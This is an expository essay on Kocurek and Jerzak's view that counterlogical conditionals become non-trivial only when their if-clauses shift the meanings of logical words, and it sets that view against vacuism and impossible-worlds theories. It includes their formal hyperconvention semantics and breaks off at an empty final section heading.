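# Kocurek and Jerzak's counterconventional account of counterlogical conditionals

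## Conditionals whose if-clause contradicts logic

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case", which philosophers abbreviate as A □→ B. People use counterfactuals to work out what would have followed from something that did not happen: if it had not snowed, the train would have been on time. Usually the if-clause describes something that could have happened. When it describes something that could not have happened under any circumstances, the conditional is a counterpossible. When it goes as far as contradicting the laws of logic, the conditional is a counterlogical. The philosophers Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021), offer these examples, among others:

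- If France were both a monarchy and not a monarchy, then the revolutionists would be very confused.
- If the Liar sentence were both true and not true, then the moon would be made of green cheese.

The Liar sentence is "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it is not true, and not true if it is. The France conditional sounds true. The green cheese one sounds false, since even someone who thinks the Liar is both true and not true has no reason to expect cheese on the moon. But both if-clauses are contradictions, so it is hard to see what could make one conditional true and the other false. Kocurek and Jerzak hold that such conditionals can differ in truth value only when the if-clause changes what words like "not" and "and" mean. This puts them between two camps that disagree about counterpossibles in general.

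### Why the standard theory makes them all true

Most work on counterfactuals starts from a theory that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and ranks them by how close (roughly, how similar) they are to the actual world. The truth condition is:

A □→ B is true if and only if B holds at all the closest possible worlds where A holds.

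In the train example, this means checking whether the train is on time in every world that differs from the actual one only as much as the lack of snow requires.

If A is impossible, it holds at no possible world. The conditional is false only if B fails at one of the closest worlds where A holds, and there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. In the survey *Counterpossibles*, Kocurek compares this to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants. If the office contains no zebras, that claim is true, and so is the claim that all of them are going without pants. In the same way, the theory makes it true both that the revolutionists would be very confused and that they would not be confused at all.

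Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is trivially true. Nonvacuism is the view that some are true and others false, depending on their content.

Vacuism does not stand or fall with the picture of worlds. Lewis had a separate argument about counterlogicals, which Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* (2017), spells out. It goes like this:

1. Suppose A is a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so A entails B, whatever B is.
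2. Everything counterfactually implies itself, so A □→ A.
3. People can draw deductions inside a counterfactual: if C entails B, and A □→ C, then A □→ B.
4. Put A in the place of C. Then A □→ B.

A nonvacuist who accepts classical logic has to give up step 2 or step 3, and normally gives up step 3 for impossible if-clauses.

A conditional can be trivially true and still useful, and Williamson complains that critics confuse triviality with uselessness. Suppose someone wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same person, and a trusted friend says that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. The listener knows that 2 + 2 could not be 5, and so learns that Plato and Socrates could not have been the same person. The remark was informative, although on the vacuist view it would have been just as true with any other then-clause.

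### Do the intuitions come from a faulty shortcut?

The main evidence against vacuism is that many counterpossibles sound false. The standard example, from Daniel Nolan, is the claim that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared. Hobbes, a philosopher, did try to square the circle, a geometrical construction that mathematicians later proved impossible. The children surely would not have cared if he had secretly succeeded, because they would never have heard about it and had worse things to worry about.

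Some examples come from working science. Kocurek's survey reports Matthias Jenny's argument about computability theory, where researchers ask which problems an algorithm could solve given the answer to some other problem. Jenny reads this as a counterfactual: one problem is solvable relative to another if it would be solvable were the other solvable. No algorithm can solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), so a conditional about what would follow if one could is a counterpossible. If all counterpossibles were true, every problem would count as solvable relative to the halting problem, contrary to the theory. A vacuist can answer that the counterfactual is a teaching aid that the theory does not need.

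Williamson has an error theory for the intuitions themselves. People judge a counterfactual by supposing the if-clause and then seeing whether they accept the then-clause under that supposition. This habit leads them to adopt a rule of thumb that A □→ B and A □→ C are inconsistent whenever B and C are. In the Hobbes case, people imagine Hobbes alone in a room doing geometry, without considering that the construction is impossible. They conclude that the children would not have cared, and therefore reject the claim that the children would have cared.

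The rule is reliable when A is possible, because then there are worlds where A holds, and B and C cannot both hold at any of them. When A is impossible, both conditionals are true, so people who follow the rule reject a truth. Williamson finds the same mistake in the judgment that "Every golden mountain is a valley" is false. It sounds false because every golden mountain is obviously a mountain, but modern logic counts both sentences as true, since there are no golden mountains.

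Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, reply with pairs of sentences that the rule gets wrong. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both sound true, although under the rule people should reject one of them. If the then-clauses are changed to "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both conditionals sound false.

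Williamson can explain the rain pair, because people can override a rule of thumb when they stop to think. Williamson even uses sentences of this form to show that nonvacuists, too, must admit the rule is fallible. Kocurek remarks that this makes it difficult to say what would count as evidence against the theory. The Tuesday pair is harder to explain, because the rule only leads people to reject a conditional once they have accepted a conflicting one, and here they accept neither.

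Berto and colleagues also call the rule ad hoc, arguing that nothing supports it except the intuitions Williamson wants to explain away. That seems too strong, since Williamson cites psychological experiments in which people treated conditionals with the same if-clause and contradictory then-clauses as inconsistent.

Torza (2026) raises a more recent objection in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* To get from the habit of supposing to the rule about conflicting conditionals, Williamson has to assume that people reject inconsistent pairs of statements under any supposition. Torza doubts this, because someone who supposes that a figure is a round square will accept, under that supposition, that it is round and that it is square. People may avoid inconsistency only when the supposition is itself consistent. If so, the habit of supposing need not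 mislead them about counterpossibles, and vacuism could still be true.

I think this repair would cost the vacuist something, however.

A habit that never leads to mistakes about impossible suppositions can explain why the Hobbes conditional sounds false only if people fail to notice that the supposition is inconsistent. That is plausible for the Hobbes conditional, but not for the green cheese conditional, where the contradiction is obvious.

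### If 5 + 7 were 13

Williamson also argues that the intuitions disappear when people follow an impossible supposition far enough. Someone is asked for the sum of 5 and 7, and answers 11. The claim that this person would have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13 sounds false, because 11 is not 13 either. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after subtracting 1 from each side eleven more times, 0 would be 1. The person gave 0 right answers, so the number of right answers would have been 1, and the person would have got the sum right.

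Berto and colleagues answer that the two verdicts assume different amounts of background. To conclude that the person would have got the sum wrong, one only has to hold fixed the question, the answer given, and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also needs the ordinary facts about subtracting 1 from both sides. But because the supposition is that addition works differently, there is little reason to hold those facts fixed outside some special context.

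Mathematicians seem to apply ordinary arithmetic under impossible suppositions all the time, which is a problem for this answer. Take a proof that there is no largest prime. If p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 (the product of all the whole numbers up to p, plus 1) would be composite, because it is bigger than p. It would also be prime, because dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. No number is both, so there is no largest prime. Williamson argues that nonvacuists are not entitled to use these steps if they block the same kind of reasoning about 5 + 7.

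Berto and colleagues say that everyone holds arithmetic fixed in a proof, but not in a discussion of what the world would be like with finitely many numbers. Williamson is unconvinced, since ordinary shifts of context are easy to notice. For example, if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he might have used catapults or nuclear weapons, depending on what one holds fixed. By contrast, the conditionals about p are very hard to hear as false.

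On the vacuist view, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. Vacuists therefore also have to explain why Andrew Wiles could not have proved the theorem just by citing this conditional. Williamson answers that a step in a proof must be established, not just true. This deals with the Fermat case, but Kocurek still considers both sides' accounts of such proofs incomplete, and wants vacuists to say more about when a trivially true conditional is assertible.

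Kocurek also points out that the 5 + 7 argument does not carry over easily to "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist". We need chemistry to know that this if-clause is impossible, and no obvious chain of reasoning leads from it to an arbitrary conclusion. For a counterlogical there is such a chain, because in classical logic anything can be derived from a contradiction in a couple of lines.

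### A view between the camps

Barbara Vetter's position, which Kocurek calls epistemic nonvacuism, partly agrees with each side. It relies on an ambiguity in ordinary counterfactuals. For example, a detective has narrowed the suspects in a crime to Jones and Smith, and then learns that Smith was abroad. Asked why both were brought in, the detective says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." This is true as a report of where the evidence pointed, but false as a claim about what would have happened, since Smith would still have been abroad.

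Vetter holds that counterpossibles can be non-trivially true or false on the evidence reading, but are all trivially true on the reading about the world. Vetter tells the readings apart by checking whether swapping two names for the same thing can change the truth value. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus, whatever anyone knew about the names. But many people accept that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would still be Hesperus, and deny that it would still be Phosphorus. Vetter takes this as a sign that they have switched to the evidence reading.

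### Impossible worlds and how close they are

To make counterpossibles non-trivial without any such switch, nonvacuists usually keep the Lewis-Stalnaker truth condition but delete the word "possible". A □→ B is then true if B holds at all the closest worlds where A holds, possible or not. On the usual approach, an impossible world is a set of sentences, those true at that world, and the set need not obey the laws of logic. One such set contains "The Liar sentence is both true and not true" and leaves out "The moon is made of green cheese". If a world like that is among the closest, the green cheese conditional is false, as nonvacuists think it should be.

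Other sets contain both sentences, though. There is an impossible world for practically any combination of sentences, so whether the conditional is true depends on which worlds are closest, and it is not at all clear how to measure closeness. In *Wondering about the Impossible*, Sendłak (2024) says many consider similarity between worlds the main puzzle for this kind of theory, and argues that impossible worlds expose the problem but don't create it.

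Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno made one of the few detailed proposals for ranking impossible worlds by closeness. On their account, one impossible world is closer than another if fewer of its sentences are formally inconsistent with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications a speaker could work out a priori. Williamson objects that counting is not much help when the worlds contain infinitely many sentences, and that possible worlds are ranked by a completely different standard. In *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, Baras (2020) proves that the proposal has a counterintuitive result and finds that a suggested revision also has a surprising consequence.

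A more modest idea, also disputed, is that every possible world is closer than every impossible one, so ordinary counterfactuals never involve impossible worlds. Kocurek gives an example from David Vander Laan in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. It seems that if the program were to print "Contradiction!", arithmetic would not be consistent. But the program could print the word through a malfunction, so the if-clause is possible, and arithmetic is still consistent at every possible world where the program prints it. The intuitive answer is right only if some impossible world is closer than all of these.

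Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, distinguish impossible worlds that violate the natures of things but obey classical logic, such as worlds where gold has atomic number 50, from those that violate classical logic. Their theory uses a selection function to pick the closest worlds. If an if-clause is logically possible, the function can pick only worlds that obey classical logic. So one can suppose that gold has atomic number 50 and still use classical logic to work out what follows. Huang and Wen prove that their system is sound, complete and decidable.

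This is real progress for the gold and water examples, but it settles very little about counterlogicals. At worlds that break logic, any sentence can be true or false regardless of the others. The function's main constraint in selecting among these worlds is that the if-clause must be true there, so nothing in the system favours a world without green cheese over a world with it.

### Are counterlogicals a special case?

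Some nonvacuists hold that counterlogicals are all trivially true even though other counterpossibles are not. Kocurek and Jerzak call this view counterlogical vacuism and list Downing, Goodman and Kment among its defenders. On this view, "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" can be false, but the green cheese conditional is true. Nolan, Brogaard and Salerno, and Berto and colleagues all reject this view.

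Counterlogical vacuism, the view that all counterlogicals are trivially true, is attractive partly because it saves the logic of counterfactuals. Normally, if both Priya and Quinn would be sad in some situation, it follows that Priya would be sad. But suppose that in this situation every inference from "X and Y" to "X" has failed. Kocurek notes that someone who accepts that both would be sad should now hesitate to conclude that Priya would be, since that step uses the rule they are supposing has failed. Almost any principle of counterfactual reasoning faces a similar counterexample. If vacuism is right, these counterexamples disappear.

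However, the intuitions that persuade people to become nonvacuists are just as strong for counterlogicals. Williamson therefore thinks the compromise is unstable, because anyone who dismisses the apparent falsity of the green cheese conditional as an illusion has to explain why the apparent falsity of the water conditional is not an illusion too. Kocurek and Jerzak agree that someone who accepts non-trivial counterpossibles should also accept non-trivial counterlogicals, unless there is a strong reason to treat logic differently. They think the meanings of "not" and "and" provide such a reason.

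## The argument that the if-clause changes what logical words mean

Intuitionistic logic is a rival to classical logic that drops the law of excluded middle, the law that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute, and intuitionists do not accept that it must be either true or not true. So this conditional sounds false:

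- If intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would be true or not true.

Kocurek and Jerzak argue that the conditional is true unless "or" and "not" change their meanings inside it. They build the argument from ideas of Saul Kripke and W. V. Quine:

1. We describe a counterfactual scenario in our own language, even if the people in it speak differently.
2. Obeying the law of excluded middle is part of what "or" and "not" mean in our language.
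3. So if those words keep their meanings, "The continuum hypothesis is true or not true" correctly describes any scenario at all, including one where intuitionistic logic is correct.
4. So the conditional can be false only if the words change their meanings.

An old riddle illustrates the idea behind step 1. It asks how many legs a dog would have if people called its tail a leg. The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020), in *Against Conventional Wisdom*, describe how Kripke used the same idea to defend the claim that Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. Someone might object by imagining a world where Mars is the first bright body to appear after sunset, so that people there call Mars "Hesperus" and Venus "Phosphorus". Kripke replied that we describe this world in our own language, in which both names refer to Venus. The sentence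 "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be false as those people use it, but Hesperus would still be Phosphorus.

In the same way, people in a world with intuitionistic logic might refuse to accept the sentence "The continuum hypothesis is true or not true". But that is a fact about the sentence as they use it, and the conditional uses the sentence with our meaning.

For step 2, Quine imagined a city, Deviantsville, whose people speak English except that they infer "A and B" from A alone but refuse to infer A from "A and B". With "or" they do the opposite, inferring A from "A or B" but not "A or B" from A. They just use "and" to mean *or* and "or" to mean *and*, and nobody would conclude that they had found a logic in which conjunctions don't entail their parts. Quine thought that intuitionists do something similar in a less obvious way, and that anyone who tries to deny a law of logic "only changes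 the subject".

The argument also covers the conditional about the Liar and the green cheese. If "and" and "not" have their classical meanings there, the if-clause describes nothing that anyone can make sense of, and everything follows from it. If they have other meanings, the if-clause is not a contradiction in the classical sense. Kocurek and Jerzak bring this out by adding a few words:

- If the Liar sentence were both true and not true, with "and" and "not" understood classically, the moon would be made of green cheese.

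They find this version hard to deny, and think that anyone who did deny it would have misunderstood what classical logic is.

The contrast between the two versions has another possible explanation. In *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, Nolan defends impossible worlds and holds that the truth of a counterpossible depends on the conversation it occurs in. In what Nolan calls the logic classroom context, but not in others, almost any valid argument can be turned into a true conditional. Mentioning classical logic could create that context, changing which worlds are relevant but not what the words mean. The contrast is therefore compatible with a change of meaning but does not prove one, so the argument depends mostly on step 2.

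### If Pluto were a planet

So far the argument favours counterlogical vacuism. If meanings never shift inside a counterfactual, the continuum hypothesis conditional is true, and people who hear it as false have confused using words with talking about them. To avoid this conclusion, Kocurek and Jerzak need to show that Kripke's rule has exceptions, and their main example of one has nothing to do with logic.

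In 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) changed the definition of "planet". The astronomers were worried about objects such as Ceres and Eris, which had as good a claim to be planets as Pluto did. The new definition required a planet to clear its orbital neighbourhood, which means being much more massive than anything else near its orbit. Pluto crosses the orbit of Neptune, which is 10,000 times more massive, so Pluto became a dwarf planet. Many people were outraged, and New Mexico's legislature declared Pluto a planet whenever it passes through the state's night skies.

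Kocurek and colleagues imagine an argument between Alpha, who insists that Pluto is a planet whatever the IAU says, and Beta, who accepts the new definition. Beta points out that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too. Beta means that any definition that includes Pluto will also include Ceres and Eris, which is true and was the IAU's reason for changing the definition. If "planet" kept the meaning Beta gives it, the sentence would mean that if Pluto had cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, Ceres and Eris would have cleared theirs, which is false. To understand the sentence as Beta intends it, we have to interpret "planet" by a definition that Beta rejects.

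The names for these two readings come from Einheuser (2006), in *Counterconventional Conditionals*. Einheuser represents a world as a pair, made up of a substratum (the part of reality that does not depend on our conventions) and a carving (what our concepts impose on it). The readings differ in which member of the pair changes:

- On the **countersubstratum reading**, meanings stay fixed and the non-linguistic facts change just enough to make the if-clause true.
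- On the **counterconventional reading**, the non-linguistic facts stay fixed and the meanings change.

Einheuser wanted to defend philosophers who think that what exists depends partly on our conventions. Critics say these philosophers must believe that if our conventions had been different enough, there would have been no mountains in Africa. That conditional is absurd on the countersubstratum reading, since how we speak doesn't affect African geography. On the counterconventional reading, it means only that the same land would not count as containing mountains under different concepts.

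Einheuser thought the counterconventional reading less natural, and found it "not at all implausible" that no English expression shifts conventions. Kocurek and colleagues reply that such expressions are very common. "Pluto used to be a planet" can be true even though Pluto's orbit has not changed, and "Alpha thinks that Pluto is a planet" can be true even though Alpha knows all about the orbit. The facts and the meanings can also change together. It seems true that if Pluto were a planet, astronomers would be overwhelmed by the number of planets. For this to be true, "planet" must have a broader meaning and the astronomers must differ from the real ones, who are not overwhelmed.

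A defender of Kripke's rule could say that Beta's remark is literally false, and that hearers charitably take it as a remark about the word "planet". Kocurek and colleagues answer that no single way of reinterpreting such sentences works for all of them. "Alpha thinks that Pluto is a planet" might mean "Alpha thinks the word 'planet' should cover Pluto". But "If Pluto were a planet, Alpha would be happy" does not mean that Alpha would be happy if the word *should* have covered Pluto. This is a good reply, because letting the meaning of "planet" shift inside the sentence gives the right result in both cases.

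Kocurek and Jerzak also deny that these conditionals are about language. The if-clause changes how we apply our own labels, not which labels anyone in the scenario would use, so "if water were hydrogen peroxide" does not mean "if people classified water as hydrogen peroxide". That is why we can say that if Pluto were a planet, Ceres would be one too, even if there were no people and so no words to classify anything with.

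Whether this makes them vacuists depends partly on how vacuism is defined. According to an abstract for an earlier talk on the same work, listed on PhilEvents, all counterlogicals are vacuously true, and a shift in meaning only makes some of them look otherwise. In the paper, however, the sentences really have the shifted reading. The Pluto example supports this change, since it would be odd to say that Beta only appears to have said something true.

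### What Param and Clara disagree about

If people who accept different logics mean different things by "not", it is hard to see what they disagree about. Quine answered that they talk past each other. Kocurek and Jerzak think these people are having the same sort of argument as Alpha and Beta. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a dispute over how to use a word, carried on by using the word rather than talking about it.

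Their example is a seminar on paradoxes. Param rejects the law of non-contradiction and says that the Liar sentence is both true and not true. Clara says that no sentence can be both, and that even if the Liar were, that would not solve Curry's paradox. (Curry's paradox comes from sentences like "If this sentence is true, then pigs fly", which seem to let us prove that pigs fly without using the word "not".) Clara's answer is a counterlogical. Like Beta in the remark about Ceres, she temporarily adopts her opponent's way of talking to show what follows from it.

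Kocurek and Jerzak object to treating the dispute as one about which logic is correct, like physicists' past dispute about whether Newton was right. A logic, they argue, is always the logic of some language, so if Param and Clara speak different languages, there is no single set of laws for them to disagree about. If the dispute were instead about how English speakers use "not", a survey could settle it, and philosophers of logic would have no reason to bring up paradoxes or quantum mechanics. A survey also wouldn't show how people *ought* to reason, since an inference that everybody makes can still be fallacious.

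Kocurek and Jerzak conclude that Param is proposing that we use "not", "and" and "true" in a way that makes the Liar both true and not true. On their view, which they call logical expressivism, claims about which inferences are valid express the speaker's logical commitments and do not report facts. Param expresses a commitment to a logic by calling the Liar both true and not true, much as people express a belief by stating it, without mentioning that they believe it. Param doesn't say "According to my logic, the Liar is both true and not true", which Clara would accept at once.

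On this view, no logic is correct in itself, but some are better than others for a given purpose. Presumably everyone would agree that a logic in which everything follows from everything is a bad one to adopt.

Kocurek and Jerzak support the view with a linguistic test, based on work by Christopher Kennedy and Malte Willer. "I consider Pluto to be a planet" sounds fine. "I consider Pluto to be more than 10²² kilograms" normally sounds odd, because we can't decide Pluto's mass. In the seminar, "I consider the law of non-contradiction to be valid" sounds fine, but it becomes odd if Clara adds "in classical logic", since neither of them gets to decide what is valid there. It would also be odd for a student to write "I consider the law of excluded middle to be valid" on a problem set, because the logic is already fixed for the problem set.

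The test shows that "valid" can behave like "planet", but not that validity is up to us. "I consider lying wrong" also sounds fine, and many people who say it would deny that they could make lying acceptable by using "wrong" differently. Kocurek and Jerzak don't require speakers to think their disputes are about words, and they acknowledge that their case for expressivism is not conclusive.

### Sharing a meaning while disputing its laws

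The argument's weakest premise is that the laws of logic are part of what logical words mean. An anonymous referee pointed out to Kocurek and Jerzak that, on most theories of meaning, two people can mean the same thing by a word while disagreeing about what follows from it. Someone who thinks that "Amber is mean" follows from "Amber is a cat" is wrong about cats, but doesn't mean anything unusual by "cat". Likewise, it seems a logician could weaken one law slightly, to deal with the paradoxes, and still mean what everyone else means by "not".

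Kocurek and Jerzak answer "perhaps" in a footnote. In that case, whether a dispute about logic is a metalinguistic negotiation depends on how far apart the two sides are and whether the meaning they share already includes the laws.

This is a large concession. The Deviantsville example is convincing because its people have completely swapped two words. Intuitionists agree with classical logicians about most inferences involving "or" and "not", so they may be more like the person who is wrong about cats. If they are, and the shared meaning doesn't include the law of excluded middle, the continuum hypothesis conditional could be false without a change of meaning. It would be like the conditional about water and hydrogen peroxide, where the words seem to keep their meanings and the only question is whether an impossible supposition makes everything true.

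Kocurek and colleagues face a similar objection about planets, that the IAU *discovered* something about them rather than redefining the word. They reply that anyone who thinks so can use a different example, such as martinis or smartphones, which plainly have no hidden nature to discover. Changing the example doesn't help with logic, because the dispute is over whether "not" is more like "martini" or more like "water".

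Some of these conditionals can also be explained without changes of meaning. Sandgren and Tanaka's *Two Kinds of Logical Impossibility* discusses conditionals that suppose some other logic is correct. It takes its name for them, "countermetalogicals", from Kocurek and Jerzak, and raises no objection to their account. One example is that if the Logic of Paradox, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, were correct, it would be impossible to validly infer every proposition from a contradiction. Even a committed classical logician should accept this, and should reject the same claim about classical logic.

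To evaluate such a conditional, Sandgren and Tanaka suppose that the actual laws are those of the logic in question, and then ask what would violate them. They therefore distinguish two ways a world can be logically impossible, by having laws that differ from ours or by breaking our laws. A world governed by the Logic of Paradox need not contain any true contradictions, so its laws can differ from classical ones without anything in it breaking a classical law.

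Kocurek and Jerzak's account easily handles their main examples, where the then-clause is about which inferences are valid. The continuum hypothesis conditional is harder, because its then-clause uses "or" and "not" to describe the scenario, and Quine would ask what those words mean there. Kocurek and Jerzak adapt the distinction in their answer. The Liar cannot be both true and not true under our logic, but it can be under the logic that the if-clause leads us to adopt. If the if-clause specifies the classical meanings, that is impossible under both logics. A counterlogical is non-trivial only if its if-clause is coherent under the logic it leads us to adopt.

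### If water were hydrogen peroxide

"If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" sounds false because hydrogen peroxide is toxic, and nobody seems to be using "water" in a new way. If this conditional is false when its words keep their usual meanings, we need impossible worlds to explain why. We could then use impossible worlds for counterlogicals too, without supposing that the if-clause changes what logical words mean.

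Kocurek and Jerzak first reply that the argument works equally well in reverse. We already need shifting meanings for the Pluto conditional, and impossible worlds don't help there, because Pluto could have cleared its orbit. They also reply that it is not arbitrary to use shifting meanings for logic and impossible worlds for water. They have given a reason to think that "not" changes its meaning in the Liar conditional, and there is no similar reason in the case of "water" here.

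The first reply shows only that we need both tools, not which one to use for counterlogicals. The second shows more, but it depends on the disputed premise about what logical words mean.

Kocurek and Jerzak are also drawn to a more radical proposal, though they do not fully defend it. It holds that an impossible world is just a possible world under a different description, and that every counterpossible is trivially true unless some word in it changes meaning. When we suppose that water is hydrogen peroxide, we picture lakes and oceans full of hydrogen peroxide and stipulate that this stuff is "water". When we suppose that Sam, a person, is a salmon, we picture a salmon and stipulate that it is "Sam". Kripke thought that people who do this have failed to imagine anything impossible. Kocurek and Jerzak prefer Peter Kung's view that imagining the impossible is labeling a scenario in this way.

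Theodore Locke holds a related view, which starts from modal normativism, Amie Thomasson's theory that claims about necessity convey rules for using words and do not describe reality. Sud, in *Modal Normativism on Semantic Rules*, gives the example "Necessarily all bachelors are unmarried", which conveys that we ought to apply "bachelor" only where we also apply "unmarried". Kocurek and Jerzak report that, for Locke, a counterpossible about metaphysics illustrates what would follow from changing such rules, although it uses the words and doesn't mention them. Locke does not add that impossible worlds are possible worlds under other descriptions.

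Kocurek and Jerzak say only that the meanings of mathematical words may shift. The idea helps with the person who answers 11 when asked for the sum of 5 and 7. Suppose that "if 5 + 7 were 13" gives "+" a new meaning that differs from the old one only for 5 and 7. Then 5 + 6 is still 11, and Williamson's argument that 0 would equal 1 fails at its first step. What follows from the supposition depends on how much of the old meaning remains. It is much harder to say which word changes its meaning in "If Fermat's Last Theorem had failed", or what the new meaning is, since the speaker usually has no particular numbers in mind.

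### Cohen's question

Kocurek and Jerzak begin and end their paper with a puzzle from Daniel Cohen. Modus ponens lets us infer Q from "If P, then Q" and P. Modus tollens lets us infer "not P" from "If P, then Q" and "not Q". Cohen asks us to suppose that modus ponens fails, and also that its failure implies that modus tollens fails. Would modus tollens then fail too?

It seems that it would, given the two suppositions. But we need modus ponens to draw that conclusion from them, and modus ponens is the rule we are supposing to have failed.

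Kocurek and Jerzak think the question is hard only because it is ambiguous. They answer yes on the countersubstratum reading, because "implies" keeps its actual meaning and so modus tollens fails in any scenario that fits both suppositions. They answer no on the counterconventional reading, because modus ponens is not valid by the conventions that the if-clause introduces. This only shows that the failure of modus tollens doesn't follow from the suppositions, and modus tollens could still fail in that scenario for some other reason.

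## The formal semantics and its comparison with impossible worlds

To answer Cohen's question in two ways, Kocurek and Jerzak need a theory in which the meaning of "implies" can change while the facts stay the same. Their formal semantics evaluates each sentence at a possible world together with an interpretation of the language. They call the interpretation a hyperconvention, after Allan Gibbard's "hyperplan", a plan for every conceivable situation.

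In an earlier version of the theory, only atomic sentences such as "Pluto is a planet", which contain no logical words, could change their meanings. That version handles Beta's remark about Ceres, but it makes every counterlogical trivially true, because "and" and "not" always keep their classical meanings. The 2021 paper lets the logical words change meaning too.

### The definitions

The theory starts with a set W of possible worlds and identifies what a sentence expresses with the set of worlds where it is true. The meaning of "not" is then an operation that takes the set of worlds where A is true and returns the set where "not A" is true.

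- A **hyperconvention** c assigns a set of worlds to each atomic sentence, and an operation on sets of worlds to each of "not", "and", "or", "if … then" (the ordinary truth-functional one), "necessarily" and "possibly". Any operation is allowed.
- An **index** is a pair (w, c) of a world and a hyperconvention.
- A hyperconvention is **classical** if its operations are the usual ones. For example, "not A" is true at exactly the worlds where A is not, and "A and B" is true at exactly the worlds where both A and B are.
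- A **selection function** f takes a set of indices and a starting index, and returns the indices in play as the closest ones.

Truth at an index works as follows:

- An atomic sentence p is true at (w, c) if and only if w is in the set c assigns to p.
- "Not A" is true at (w, c) if and only if w is in the set that c's operation for "not" returns, given the set of worlds where A is true under c. The other connectives work the same way.
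- A □→ B is true at (w, c) if and only if B is true at every index in f([A], w, c), where [A] is the set of all indices at which A is true.

An inference is valid if, in every model, its conclusion is true at every *classical* index where its premises are true. This keeps the logic classical outside counterfactuals. "The continuum hypothesis is true or not true" is valid, but it can be false in the then-clause of a counterfactual, because the selected index may not be classical.

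On the countersubstratum reading, the selected indices differ from the starting index only in their world. On a purely counterconventional reading, they differ only in their hyperconvention. In many ordinary cases, they differ in both.

Kocurek and Jerzak reject the view, which might seem simpler, that each world supplies its own interpretation, the one its speakers use. One reason is that people can truly say that if Pluto were a planet, the solar system would have many more planets than it actually has. On that view, adopting a new interpretation means treating another world as the actual one. "Actually" would then refer to that world, and since no world has more planets than itself, the conditional would be false.

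### A model with two worlds

Let r be "It is raining" and m be "The moon is made of green cheese". Suppose there are two worlds, w1 and w2. It is raining at w1 only, and the moon is made of green cheese at neither. The hyperconvention c is classical, and the hyperconvention d is like c except that its operation for "not" sends {w1} to {w1, w2}.

| Sentence | Where it is true under c | Where it is true under d |
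|---|---|---|
| r | w1 | w1 |
| m | nowhere | nowhere |
| not r | w2 | w1 and w2 |
| r and not r | nowhere | w1 |

Suppose we start at (w1, c), and the selection function picks (w1, d) for the if-clause "r and not r". Then "(r and not r) □→ m" is false, because m is false at (w1, d), and "(r and not r) □→ r" is true, because r is true there. The weather and the moon are unchanged, since the world is still w1.

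"(r and not r) □→ not r" is also true. This matches Berto and colleagues' two sentences about rain, which both sound true. To make both of their Tuesday sentences false, we can add a second rainy world where it is Tuesday, use a similar negation, and let the function pick both rainy worlds.

To hold c fixed, Kocurek and Jerzak borrow two operators from hybrid logic, a kind of modal logic with names for the points at which sentences are evaluated. The operator ↓i lets i name the current interpretation, and @i means "according to i". The green cheese conditional becomes:

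↓i.(@i(r and not r) □→ m)

At (w1, c), i names c. The if-clause now requires "r and not r" to be true according to c, wherever we evaluate it. The table shows that this never happens, so the if-clause isn't true at any index. If we assume Success, the condition that selected indices always satisfy the if-clause, then the function returns no indices and the conditional is trivially true, whatever its then-clause. Without Success, the function could still return (w1, d), and the conditional would be false.

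This formula fixes only the meaning of the if-clause. When the if-clause is possible, the function could still pick an index with another hyperconvention and so change the meaning of the then-clause. To prevent this, Kocurek and Jerzak add "and i is the current interpretation" to the if-clause. They put the "and" inside the "according to" operator so that its meaning can't change either.

### Why both theories validate the same inferences

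On the usual impossible-worlds theory, a world that violates the laws of logic is just a list of sentences. Kocurek and Jerzak prove that this theory and theirs validate the same inferences in the basic language, which has the six connectives and □→ but no "according to" operator.

The proof turns each kind of model into the other, and one direction is easy. Starting from a classical index (w, c), we treat every index containing c as a possible world and every other index as an impossible world, whose list contains the sentences true at that index. The selection function stays the same.

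In the other direction, for any list of sentences, however incoherent, we have to find an index where exactly those sentences are true. We give each sentence A its own world, w_A, as a label, and set aside one extra world, w0. We then choose a hyperconvention under which A is true at w_A, also at w0 if A is on the list, and nowhere else. Since no two sentences are true at the same set of worlds, an operation for "not" can send the set for A to the set we want for "not A".

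Suppose the list contains p and "not p" but leaves out q. Each of these three sentences is true at its own label, but only p and "not p" are also true at w0, so a contradiction holds at w0 without q holding there.

Hyperconventions do not interpret □→, so the truth of counterfactuals depends on the selection function instead. Different if-clauses are true at different sets of indices, so the function can make a separate selection for each. If the list pairs only B and C with A in counterfactuals of the form A □→ …, the function selects, for A at w0, an index where B and C are the only true sentences.

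So no inference in the basic language can support one theory over the other. The problem of closeness also remains, since the green cheese conditional is false in the two-world model only because we stipulated that the function picks (w1, d). If the function had picked an index where m means something true, the conditional would have been true.

Kocurek and Jerzak hold that the conversation determines which indices are closest. That may explain why "moon" and "cheese" keep their meanings, since nobody is disputing them, but it does not settle which of the many non-classical meanings of "not" is closest to ours.

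### What compositional truth adds

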